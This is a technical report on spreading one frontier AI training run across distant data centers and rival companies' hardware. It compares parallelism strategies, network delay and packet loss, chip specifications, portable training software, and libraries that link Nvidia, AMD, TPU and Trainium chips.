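A pipeline across rival companies would be awkward because each would hold only some of the model's layers, and none could continue without the others. With data parallelism, every company has a complete copy of the model, so if one company's site fails, the others lose only its share of the batch. The partners would therefore have a strong reason to pay for enough fiber to keep data parallelism practical.

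A hierarchical version of data parallelism could also reduce traffic between buildings. Each building keeps a complete set of parameters, so its GPUs fetch parameters locally and send only the building's summed gradient to the other buildings. In the 17-billion-parameter test, this made steps 6.8 percent faster at an oversubscription of 16 to 1. At lower ratios, steps were slightly slower because the method uses more memory, so the GPUs have to use smaller microbatches. The method should be more useful for models with many experts, whose parameters account for most of the traffic.

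### What distance costs

To study longer links, Li and colleagues simulated a production run of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs. They raised the one-way delay between buildings from 50 microseconds (10 km of fiber) to 1,000 microseconds (about 200 km). Training steps became only slightly longer if the network lost no packets, but the same distance slowed them much more when 1 packet in 5,000 was lost.

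| Packets lost | Data parallelism between buildings | Pipeline parallelism between buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 percent longer steps | 10 percent longer steps |
| 1 in 5,000 | 30 percent longer steps | 93 percent longer steps |

Lost packets waste bandwidth because, under the usual protocol for these networks, a sender that learns of a missing packet resends it along with everything it sent afterward. On a longer link, the sender learns of the loss later and has more to resend. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as its networks inside buildings.

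Oversubscription did less harm at this scale. When the researchers raised it to four times the normal level for one of Meta's multi-building regions, the pipeline arrangement was at most 6.6 percent slower than the data-parallel one.

A configuration that works well inside a building can still fail over a long link. In another simulation, the researchers used only two pipeline stages and data-parallel groups of 1,024 GPUs. The groups passed data around a ring, with each GPU sending only a small slice at a time, so signal delay made up most of the communication time. Each step required 62 of these exchanges. A delay of 1,000 microseconds slowed this run far more than the one in the table. Distant sites therefore need an exchange that crosses the long link in a few large transfers.

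The researchers also timed individual exchanges between GPUs on a physical test network with spools of up to 500 km of optical fiber, but they did not train a model at that distance. Most exchange times grew in proportion to distance, which supports the way they modeled distance in the simulations. The exception was an all-reduce of 2 gigabytes among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

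Some network hardware also limits long-distance traffic. Packet spraying, which spreads packets over many routes, works well between nearby buildings. But one common Nvidia network card can track only 512 unconfirmed packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes. At a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second, however much fiber is available. Engineers can open more connections or choose a different routing method, but they have to know about the limit first. In a merged run, they would need to find such limits in several companies' equipment.

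### What Meta's optimizer gained

Li and colleagues wrote a program, ScaleAcross Explorer, to search for the fastest configuration. Engineers enter the model's design, the batch size, the network layout, and the GPUs' speed and memory. The program generates combinations of the five kinds of parallelism that fit in memory, estimates how long a training step would take with each, and selects the fastest. There can be trillions of combinations, so it tries a random sample and then looks for small improvements to the best ones.

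On 128 GPUs in two clusters 10 km apart, the program's configurations cut the 40-billion-parameter model's step time by 9 to 54 percent compared with Meta's production settings. The 17-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs gained 0.1 to 65 percent. In simulation, the 100,000-GPU run gained only 1 to 8 percent. Meta's engineers had already made the right choice for the longest links in that run, so most of the gain came from shortening the pipelines inside buildings.

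The large gains on small clusters still matter for a merger, because they show how much a run can lose when engineers reuse settings on a network with very different links. Rivals would have no shared production settings to start from. The program would need more work before it could help them, because Li and colleagues mainly studied pairs of buildings with similar hardware. They list different generations of accelerators and uneven distances as future extensions.

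They also used only methods that are mathematically equivalent to training in a single cluster, so that if a model learned badly, its developers wouldn't have to wonder whether the network caused the problem. Rivals that must debug a model together would have even more reason to want such methods.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

In the best-documented run between distant regions, Nvidia trained its model Nemotron-4 340B across Oracle data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Nvidia used 1,536 GPUs at each site. For comparison, it also trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago alone.

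The two-site run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent. Nvidia's engineers used the staged all-reduce described earlier. They also kept the optimizer's data within each site and split the long-distance transfers into pieces that could overlap with computation. On a million accelerators, a 4 percent loss would equal 40,000 idle chips, which is small compared with what a second large site could add.

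The test shows that a 21-millisecond delay is no obstacle to training in step. It is less informative about bandwidth at larger scales. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is about 5.4 terabits, whether 3,000 or 100,000 GPUs produce it. With the same batch, 100,000 GPUs would finish each step in about a thirtieth of the time, so the link would need about thirty times the capacity. Nvidia doesn't give the link's capacity or the batch size, so there is no way to calculate how much spare capacity the link had.

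### Prometheus

Meta's newest large cluster is Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. Meta used the cluster's first phase to train the Muse models, including its new frontier model Muse Wonder, and kept goodput above 85 percent in the main training phase. The cluster contains two generations of Nvidia hardware, and a third, Vera Rubin, is due soon. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs, "all functioning in lockstep".

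*Meta Prometheus* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images and public filings to describe the site, a mixture of ordinary data centers, weatherproof tents and rented buildings along the whole length of a business park. It estimates that in late summer 2026 the operating buildings had the computing power of about 536,000 H100 GPUs and that their computers drew 471 megawatts. It projects 1.16 million H100-equivalents and about a gigawatt by the third quarter of 2028.

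Meta's million GPUs would be considerably more than Epoch AI's projection. Epoch AI believes that Prometheus uses Nvidia's B300 chips, each of which does a little over twice the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100, so its projection corresponds to about half a million B300s. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, a million B300s would need about 2 gigawatts. Either Meta plans to grow well beyond the buildings Epoch AI has identified, or it counts GPUs differently.

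The network that joins the buildings is more certain. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), an extra layer of switches connects the buildings' separate networks. Its links can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, about three to eight times the capacity of each link in Epoch AI's planned ring. A region is usually a group of five or more buildings at one location. At 16 petabits per second, the gradient of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take 5 milliseconds to send. The extra layer also joins two different designs of building network, which is encouraging for a merger because rivals' networks would differ too.

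Prometheus is still a local cluster, with buildings much closer together than rivals' campuses usually are. Meta intends to go further. Its executive Rabinovitsj spoke of millions of GPUs in multiple regions, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Li and colleagues mention regions more than 200 km apart with oversubscription of 8 to 1 or higher. For those distances, they provide simulations and network measurements but no results from production use.

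### Fairwater and other linked sites

Microsoft has made the boldest announcement about long-distance training. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each site as a single cluster of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs on a network that can connect hundreds of thousands of them. A dedicated fiber network links the sites to each other and to older clusters. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes GPUs at several sites updating one model at the same time, which would be training in step.

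These accounts describe the sites' purpose but don't name a model that Microsoft trained across both. The Wisconsin site was still under construction when Microsoft presented the linked sites in November 2025. The company finished its first data center there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, described training across regions as a problem that nobody had "really run into" yet because other companies hadn't reached Microsoft's scale.

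Microsoft trained its own large model of 2026 at a single site. Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, reports that the company trained MAI-Base-1, the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 GPUs in one cluster. That many GPUs easily fit at one site, so Microsoft had nothing to gain from using two. Limited network capacity is unlikely to have kept the run at one site, because Microsoft's wide-area AI network, at its full 400 terabits per second, could send the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds.

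OpenAI has more reason to spread its runs, and Microsoft says the linked sites will support OpenAI among other developers. Before Fairwater, Microsoft built OpenAI a large cluster in Arizona. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the cluster has about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings, which Microsoft filled with successive generations of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025.

Google now offers equipment for far larger training runs than the ones its Gemini reports describe. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites. The same network design supports up to 80,000 Nvidia GPUs in one data center and 960,000 across sites. Vahdat and Lohmeyer don't report a run of that size. They describe TPU and GPU clusters separately and don't report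 a run that combines the two.

Google's long-distance connections differ from Meta's. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a dedicated network that carries traffic between accelerators inside a data center. Traffic between sites uses a second network, which also connects the accelerators to storage. Meta instead extends the network between its GPUs directly to other buildings. A company joining a merged run with Google would therefore have to connect to a different part of the system than one joining with Meta.

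It is less clear whether Anthropic and xAI have spread one training run across data centers. Amazon has built Anthropic a cluster called Project Rainier, with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips in several data centers. xAI trained Grok 3 at one location in Memphis and has since built a second large site nearby. Both companies therefore have machines that could share a run. But those machines can also run many separate jobs, so a cluster's size and layout don't show that one model used all of it.

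### One company in control

Firms have not needed to own all the buildings they use. Prometheus includes rented buildings, and Nvidia ran its 1,000 km test in Oracle's data centers. But in every case, one company decided what the machines would do. Meta could clear five data centers for one cluster. It could also switch off the standard congestion control on its training network, because its own software managed traffic at both ends and its switches had deep buffers. If a rival connected machines that sent data in less predictable bursts, leaving congestion control off might no longer be safe.

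Each company also used one set of training software at every site in a run to divide the model, schedule the exchanges and combine the gradients. Rivals have spent years developing their own versions and would have to choose one or make several work together.

Chips are the largest difference between these runs and one spread across rival firms. The GPU runs described here used Nvidia hardware, and Google's Gemini runs used TPUs. Nvidia describes data and pipeline parallelism as ways to hide hardware differences between sites, but both halves of its test had the same number of Nvidia GPUs. Meta deploys five or six kinds of hardware a year and has found that, even though it chooses and controls these machines itself, the variety makes work hard to move between them and leaves some underused. Its engineers have called for new software and common standards so that one job can run on different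 hardware in different places.

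## How do Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips differ, and can one program run on all three?

Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all spend most of a training run multiplying large grids of numbers, and developers can already write one model program that trains on any of them. Making that program run fast on each chip is harder because the chips have different proportions of arithmetic, memory and network capacity, and each maker supplies much of the software between the program and its own hardware.

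### Three current chips

Chips can store a number in 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and saves memory but makes each value less precise. The table therefore lists a separate speed for each format, in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second).

| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 35 petaflops | 12.6 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
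| 8-bit arithmetic | 17.5 petaflops | about 6.3 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4 petaflops | – | 0.67 petaflops |
| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB per second | 6.5 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second |
| Links to neighboring chips | 3 TB per second | 2.4 TB per second | 2.56 TB per second |
| Chips on the fastest network | 72 | 9,600 | 144 |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product page, and the Trainium3 figures come from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Most of the TPU 8t figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). It gives only a 4-bit speed, but it states that 4-bit numbers double the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, which implies that the 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed. The TPU 8t's link speed comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting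 AI training and inference leaps*. Link speeds are only roughly comparable because makers don't always specify whether they count both directions.

All the arithmetic speeds here are "dense", meaning the chip processes every number in the grid. Makers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume the chip can skip many zeros. For Trainium3 in 16-bit arithmetic, the sparse figure is almost four times the dense one, so comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed can be badly misleading.

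One Rubin GPU matches six Trainium3 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, seven in 8-bit and fourteen in 4-bit. The ratio doubles from 8-bit to 4-bit because Trainium3 is no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. The number of accelerators is therefore a poor measure of a merged run's size. A million Trainium3 chips have the same peak 8-bit speed as about 144,000 Rubin GPUs.

The chips also differ in their balance of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. To run at full 8-bit speed, Trainium3 must perform about 510 operations on each byte it loads from memory, Rubin about 910 and the TPU 8t about 970. A layer that performs 600 operations per byte could run at full speed on Trainium3, but memory delays would leave Rubin's arithmetic units idle about a third of the time. The balance between arithmetic speed and link bandwidth varies even more. Rubin can do about 5,800 operations for every byte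 its links can carry, the TPU 8t 2,600 and Trainium3 1,000. Splitting a layer across many chips therefore slows Trainium3 relatively little.

The networks also have different shapes. Switches connect all 144 Trainium3 chips in a group to one another, and Nvidia's racks also use switches. Google's TPU 8t chips form a three-dimensional grid with wraparound edges, and each chip links directly only to its neighbors. Messages to other chips pass through the chips in between, which can take up to 16 hops in a block of 1,024 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi consider this grid very efficient for ordinary dense models, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. It is slower for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to reach any other. Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, uses a different network that needs at most seven hops.

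These differences affect how each site would divide a model. A 5-trillion-parameter model needs about 50 terabytes at ten bytes per parameter. A Rubin rack and a full Trainium3 group each have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, so one copy of the model would fill more than two of either and have to use the slower links between them. The same copy would take up about a fortieth of a TPU 8t pod. With data parallelism between sites, each firm could divide its own copy however it liked. But the gradient slices would then be spread across different numbers of chips at each site, and software would have to rearrange them before every exchange.

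A real merger would also include older chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the TPU 8t as "coming soon", while its predecessor, Ironwood, is generally available and delivers about 4.6 petaflops per chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the TPU 8t has 12.5 percent more memory than Ironwood but 11.5 percent less memory bandwidth, so software tuned for one may not suit the other.

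EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3. If that applies to 8-bit arithmetic, Trainium4 would reach about 25 petaflops, more than Rubin has now. Up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips will share the fastest network, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

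### The software between model and chip

A training program reaches the hardware through four layers of software, and the lower ones depend more heavily on the maker.

**Model code** describes the model and how to train it. Developers usually write it in PyTorch or JAX, two free software frameworks. This layer is easy to move between chips. AWS advertises that existing PyTorch and JAX programs run on Trainium3 without changes, and Google offers TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs.

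**The compiler** translates this code into instructions for a particular chip. It plans where data will sit in memory and merges neighboring operations so that intermediate results don't travel to memory and back. Google's compiler, XLA, can now produce programs for TPUs, GPUs and Trainium. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Meta's work adapting its training software to AMD GPUs, that much of the speed of PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, comes from years of tuning for Nvidia chips.

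**Kernels** are routines that engineers tune by hand for the most time-consuming operations, and they are closely tied to the hardware. Apple's training system AXLearn, for example, runs the same model code on all three makers' chips but uses different kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. *AXLearn* (Lee, Gunter and colleagues, 2025) lists a routine from Nvidia's library for GPUs, one written in Google's kernel language for TPUs, and one from Amazon's toolkit for Trainium.

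**The communication library** moves data between chips, for example in an all-reduce. Nvidia's is called NCCL and AMD's is called RCCL. On TPUs, the compiler can insert these transfers into the program. When Meta began working with AMD chips, RCCL was half as fast as NCCL, and engineers narrowed the gap to 10–15 percent. Part of the problem was a protocol that wrote data in 128-byte blocks, each of which was split in two because AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines. A version with 64-byte blocks doubled the speed of some transfers.

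Even when one compiler supports every chip, a program still needs tuning for each type. Lee and colleagues found that XLA often gives reasonable speed at first, but that the best speed requires compiler hints, hand-tuned kernels and a choice of which intermediate results to store. AXLearn keeps these choices in "mesh rules" of about ten lines, one for each type of chip, so the model code stays the same. On Google's TPU v5e, where fast links connect blocks of up to 256 chips, the example rule spreads one copy of the model across each block and uses data parallelism between blocks. On Nvidia's H100, where only eight GPUs share the fastest links, the example rule uses tensor parallelism within each group of eight.

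### Why speed doesn't carry over

In Meta's tests, the relative speed of AMD and Nvidia GPUs depended on the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200, which have almost the same peak 16-bit speed (2.3 and 2.25 petaflops) and the same peak memory bandwidth. They trained ten of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch size. The AMD chips averaged 101 percent of the Nvidia chips' speed, with a range of 82 to 130 percent across models.

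Some of the variation comes from how chips cut up large multiplications. A chip divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one of its computing units. If there are 20 tiles and 8 units, the work takes three rounds, and half the units are idle in the last one. A chip with 10 units would finish in two rounds with none idle. Model dimensions chosen to fit one chip may therefore leave part of another chip unused in every layer.

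Speed also depends on which number formats a chip supports. The slowest of the ten models on AMD hardware relied on TF32, an Nvidia format that the MI350X lacks, so the AMD chip has to emulate each TF32 multiplication with three 16-bit ones.

Other slowdowns come from the chip's design. Nvidia GPUs run threads, the small units of parallel work, in groups of 32, while AMD GPUs run them in groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 can therefore leave half of an AMD group idle. AMD's MI350X consists of eight smaller computing chips, each with its own fast memory. When thousands of threads update the same number, these chips must coordinate, which can make a kernel more than ten times slower than on Nvidia's B200. Meta's engineers made one kernel about four times faster on the AMD chip by having nearby threads add up their results first and send only the total.

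Differences in memory can reverse the ranking. During training, a chip either stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass, or discards them and computes them again. AMD's MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's B200 has 180. In a test with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X was 35 percent faster because it could store all of these results, while the B200 had to recompute a large part of them.

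In a merged run, each site could choose its own kernels, share of the batch and rule for storing or recomputing results, because none of these changes the model. But the partners would have to agree on one set of layers, widths and experts, and any choice would suit some firms' chips better than others. They would also have to measure the speed of every chip on that particular model, because they could not work out how to divide the batch from peak figures.

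### The same weights can give different answers

Two chips can process the same text with the same parameters and get slightly different results even when both work correctly. One reason is that computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for each result, and different chips divide that sum among their circuits differently.

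The differences are larger in formats with few bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale, while the MXFP4 format on Trainium3 uses blocks of 32, so the same parameter can round to different values. Amazon has since announced another 4-bit encoding of its own. Chips also differ in which 8-bit formats they support. Lee and colleagues write that TPUs supported training with 8-bit integers, which are evenly spaced, while H100s also supported an 8-bit floating-point format, which is finer near zero.

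Anthropic's September 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the trouble that such differences can cause in serving Claude to users, though not in training it. The company runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. According to snowan's notes on the report, each platform needs its own optimizations but must meet strict standards of equivalence. Three overlapping faults nevertheless made Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

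InfoQ (2025) summarizes three faults that affected Claude models. A routing error, unrelated to arithmetic, sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some output of three models, in one case for more than a week. The third fault was a hidden bug in the TPU version of the XLA compiler, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

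The compiler bug affected how the next token was chosen. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the servers used a fast approximate method to find the most likely ones. Boundary (2025) explains that the compiler ran some operations in 32-bit precision and others in 16-bit, so two parts of the program could rank tokens differently when their probabilities were nearly equal. The most likely token could then be dropped from the list. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method with higher precision.

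Diagnosis was difficult because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, which produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". A similar fault in a merged training run could be harder to notice, because there would be no users to complain about strange answers. A slightly wrong gradient from one site would be added to the sum and change every copy of the model.

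Ordinary rounding differences, by contrast, seem to do little harm in training. A gradient already contains noise because each batch is only a sample of the data, and small random errors add little to it. Meta has trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, using up to several thousand GPUs per run. Zhang and colleagues report that the training loss differed by less than 0.3 percent between the two makers' chips. A measure of prediction quality differed by no more than about 0.01 percentage points, roughly a tenth of an improvement that typically takes Meta's engineers months. However, each run used only one maker's chips, and most of Meta's evidence comes from recommendation models.

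With data parallelism, identical chips running identical software can keep their copies of the model identical, but chips from different makers may round each update differently. These small discrepancies could accumulate over hundreds of thousands of steps. The partners could prevent this by having only one site compute each part of the update and send the new parameters to the others.

Rounding differences would also limit a test for faulty hardware. To find a GPU that silently makes errors, Meta runs the same calculation on all the GPUs in one server and looks for the one whose result differs from the rest. An Nvidia GPU and a TPU could produce different results even when neither is faulty, so the test works only among chips of the same type.

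### What portability has cost and achieved

Apple began developing AXLearn in late 2021 because it didn't want to depend on one supplier. Hundreds of its engineers now use the system on clusters from several cloud companies. Lee and colleagues tested it by training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on three types of chip, with the same batch size each time.

| Hardware | Time per step | Utilization | Tokens per second per chip |
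|---|---|---|---|
| 512 Nvidia H100 | 9.2 seconds | 40 percent | 890 |
| 512 Google TPU v5p | 11.6 seconds | 68 percent | 700 |
| 1,024 Amazon Trainium2 | 11.2 seconds | 25 percent | 365 |

The three chips, all older than the ones compared above, differed in utilization. The figures imply that a Trainium2 chip has about 40 percent more peak speed than a TPU v5p, yet it trained the model at only about half the pace. If a merged run used software of this quality, much of the Trainium chips' peak capacity would go unused.

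On H100s, AXLearn was about 21 percent slower than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because XLA's support for GPUs was still immature and because Nvidia had measured Megatron-LM on its own clusters, whose networks often perform better than those of public clouds. Newer results in *AXLearn* (Zhou, 2026) show a smaller gap. On 512 B200 GPUs, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model took 4.3 seconds per step with AXLearn and 4.1 with Megatron-LM. On TPUs, AXLearn was slightly faster than MaxText, Google's open-source training program. A portable system can therefore come close to the speed of a chip maker's own software, at least at the scale of a few hundred chips.

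That took Apple's engineers years. They started with PyTorch, then rebuilt the system around JAX and XLA. In early 2024, they still could not train a 70-billion-parameter model on GPUs this way. They also found that a change for one experiment could alter another without anyone noticing, so they now store the exact settings of important runs and review every difference. They had to work closely with Google, Amazon and Nvidia to solve some hardware failures.

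Meta's port to AMD chips started from code written for Nvidia GPUs. AMD's tools translate such code automatically, but the translated programs were often slow. Later improvements to libraries, kernels and training settings made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with the direct port. Meta now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X chips, though it rarely uses more than 128 for a single model.

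The 101 percent average compares speed per chip, not speed per watt, and Meta ran the AMD chips at up to 1,000 watts and the Nvidia chips at 750. For large language models, Zhang and colleagues mention successful training on more than 2,000 MI350X chips but don't give speeds. In a small test, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated for a language model were 30 percent slower on the AMD chip. However, language models are more uniform than recommendation models and need fewer special kernels.

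AI tools have made this work much faster. Meta uses AI agents that compile the translated code and fix the errors until the program builds. Other agents tune kernels by measuring what slows them down and applying known fixes from a library. In tests on dozens of production kernels, they succeeded on more than 80 percent, and development took about a tenth of the usual time. In one case, an agent rewrote an attention kernel that had run half as fast on AMD as on Nvidia. The rewritten kernel ran 15 to 20 percent faster than the Nvidia version, and the whole model trained 25 percent faster.

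Zhang and colleagues expect the same approach to work for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, since both have a suitable compiler and kernel language. They have applied it to Meta's own chips but don't report results for TPUs or Trainium. Rivals planning a merger could probably port one agreed model faster than Apple built AXLearn, though they would still have to test it at full scale on each type of chip.

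### One program or one job

AXLearn and Meta's port each let one program run on any of several types of chip. When an engineer starts a job, AXLearn looks up the chip type, applies the matching rule and compiles the program for that chip. All the chips in the job come from one maker and use one communication system. Running the same program once on GPUs and once on TPUs produces two separate models, each with its own parameters.

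A company can also move a training job between chip makers by saving the model, stopping the run and restarting it on the other maker's chips. The parameters are only numbers, and Anthropic already serves the same Claude models on three types of chip. This gives a company more choice about where to train, but the job still uses only one kind of chip at a time.

In a merged run, GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips would all work on one job at the same time. They would have to add their gradients into a single total, although their makers' communication libraries don't normally exchange data with one another. The sites would need common rules for number formats and for which part of the gradient each message contains. They would also have to stay in step even if one site's chips ran at 25 percent of their peak speed and another's at 68 percent. Portable model code is necessary because it lets every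 site compute a gradient for the same model, but it doesn't combine those gradients.

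## Can chips from different makers train one model in step?

Researchers have trained single models in step on Nvidia and AMD GPUs together, and on more than 1,000 chips of four types. These tests were far smaller than frontier runs, and no published run appears to have combined GPUs with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. *Agora* (2026) points out that large-scale training normally assumes all the accelerators are alike. In a mixed fleet, the makers' communication libraries can't exchange data with one another, and chips that finish early must wait for the slowest.

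### Why the makers' libraries don't connect

Nvidia's library, NCCL, runs part of its code on the GPUs. That code controls the transfers and adds up incoming gradients, using instructions that only Nvidia's chips can execute. AMD's RCCL gives programmers nearly the same commands but relies on AMD's instructions. If a job loads NCCL on some machines and RCCL on others, it can't complete an all-reduce across both. NCCL also plans routes between GPUs as if they were all alike, according to *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025).

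The networks between servers are more alike than the chips. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that servers from different makers generally support remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, a network card reads data directly from one machine's memory, and a second card writes it into another's. Both cards follow a common standard, so the chips at the two ends can come from different makers.

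### Through the host or directly between chips

The simplest connection goes through the host, the ordinary processors and memory in every accelerator server. The sending chip copies its data to its host, which sends it over the network to the receiving host, which copies it to its own chip. Gloo, an open-source library from Meta, works this way. This method requires little extra work from the chip maker, because every accelerator can already exchange data with its host. But the copying is slow. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the two copies between chip and host took 3.8 times as long as two copies within the chips' own memory.

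In a direct transfer, network cards read and write the accelerators' memory without passing the data through the host's memory. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut the delay between different chips to about a tenth, on average, of the delay over an ordinary Internet-style connection through the host. The gain in training was much smaller. When 1,408 chips of two types trained a model of 100 billion parameters, using the host route lengthened each step by only 10 percent, because most of the delay overlapped with the longer computation.

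### One library on top of the makers' own

HetCCL, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, transfers data directly between different makers' chips and leaves all other communication to each maker's own library. Those libraries contain a lot of tuning that would be hard to replace. On AMD chips, for example, Zhang and colleagues got 30 percent more bandwidth in one kind of exchange by using one network connection per pair of chips, while ring exchanges needed four.

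HetCCL sends data to another maker's chip in pieces, 4 megabytes each by default. The sending chip copies a piece into a reserved part of its own memory, and a program on the host then triggers the network card to send it. The receiving network card writes the piece into a reserved part of the receiving chip's memory, and that chip moves it to its final location. The sending chip can copy the next piece while the first is on the network.

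An all-reduce is harder because some chip has to add the gradients. Writing an addition routine for every make of chip would take a lot of work, and some makers don't offer outsiders the tools to do it. HetCCL uses the makers' routines instead. Suppose chip 1 in a group from maker A holds that group's total for one slice of the gradient. HetCCL delivers maker B's total for the same slice to chip 2 of group A, then calls maker A's library, which adds the two chips' values as it would any other local data.

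Wang and colleagues tested HetCCL on Nvidia GPUs and chips from three makers they don't name. Its bandwidth between chips from different makers was 17 to 19 times Gloo's. In an all-gather, which gives every chip a copy of all the others' data, it reached 86 to 98 percent of the speed of the slower maker's own library. In an all-reduce it reached at most 71 percent. Even on 32 identical Nvidia GPUs, HetCCL reached only 59 percent of NCCL's all-reduce speed, so much of that loss comes from the method itself.

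Replacing the host route with HetCCL shortened training steps by 9 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest training test used eight servers with 64 accelerators, half of them Nvidia's. It ran at most 51 percent faster than a four-server test that also mixed chips, although perfect scaling would have doubled the speed. Wang and colleagues don't say how much of the shortfall came from mixing chips from different makers.

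*HetCCL* (2026) describes a different library with the same name, which replaces NCCL and RCCL so that existing training programs can use Nvidia and AMD GPUs together without changes. One design goal of torchcomms, PyTorch's new communication interface, is to let a single job use chips from different makers. Meta (2026) has released an AMD version of the software behind that interface, but a shared interface doesn't by itself connect Nvidia and AMD chips.

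### What a link between rival sites would need

Even the slow host route might be fast enough between distant sites. Suppose a site with 100,000 accelerators helps train the 5-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, whose gradient takes up 10 terabytes. Once the site has added up its own gradients, each accelerator holds a 100-megabyte slice. If the accelerators shared WhiteFiber's link of 136 terabits per second equally, each could send 0.17 gigabytes per second. A host route that carried just 1 gigabyte per second for each accelerator would be about six times as fast as that accelerator's share of the fiber link.

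HetCCL's slow all-reduce would be tolerable too. At 59 percent of full speed, the 0.6-second exchange would take 1 second, less than 6 percent of a 17.8-second step. The hosts could also do the addition themselves, as they do in HFReduce, a 2024 system that Wang and colleagues mention. A connection that worked reliably with every chip would therefore matter more to the partners than its peak speed.

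A pipeline between makers would be more demanding than data parallelism because its transfers are more frequent. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, data parallelism needs 2 exchanges per step that computation can't fully hide, while pipeline parallelism needs 8 and tensor parallelism 350. But most experiments so far have used pipelines, because a pipeline only has to pass data from one chip to another, without summing values across makers' chips.

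### AMD and Nvidia GPUs in one run

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (February 2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues at the company Zettabyte AI reported training on both makers' GPUs at close to full speed. They connected one server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to one with eight AMD MI325X GPUs, and trained LLaMA-8B and Qwen2-7B, each as a two-stage pipeline. The AMD GPUs had 15 of LLaMA's 32 layers and 12 of Qwen's 28, and the Nvidia GPUs had the rest. They used data parallelism only within each server.

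The mixed system, with sixteen GPUs, reached 98.2 percent of the Nvidia baseline's throughput for LLaMA and 94.4 percent for Qwen. The baseline was a single server with eight H200s. Hu and colleagues don't state whether they compared total throughput or throughput per GPU, but the result is only useful if it is per GPU. Otherwise, sixteen GPUs would have been slower than eight.

A fairer baseline is the average of the two makers' separate speeds, since half of the GPUs were AMD's. The mixed system was 0.9 percent faster than the AMD server alone for LLaMA and 2.3 percent faster for Qwen. If the speeds are read as per-GPU figures, the mixed system ran at about 99.5 percent of the average for LLaMA and 98 percent for Qwen, so combining the two makers' chips slowed training very little.

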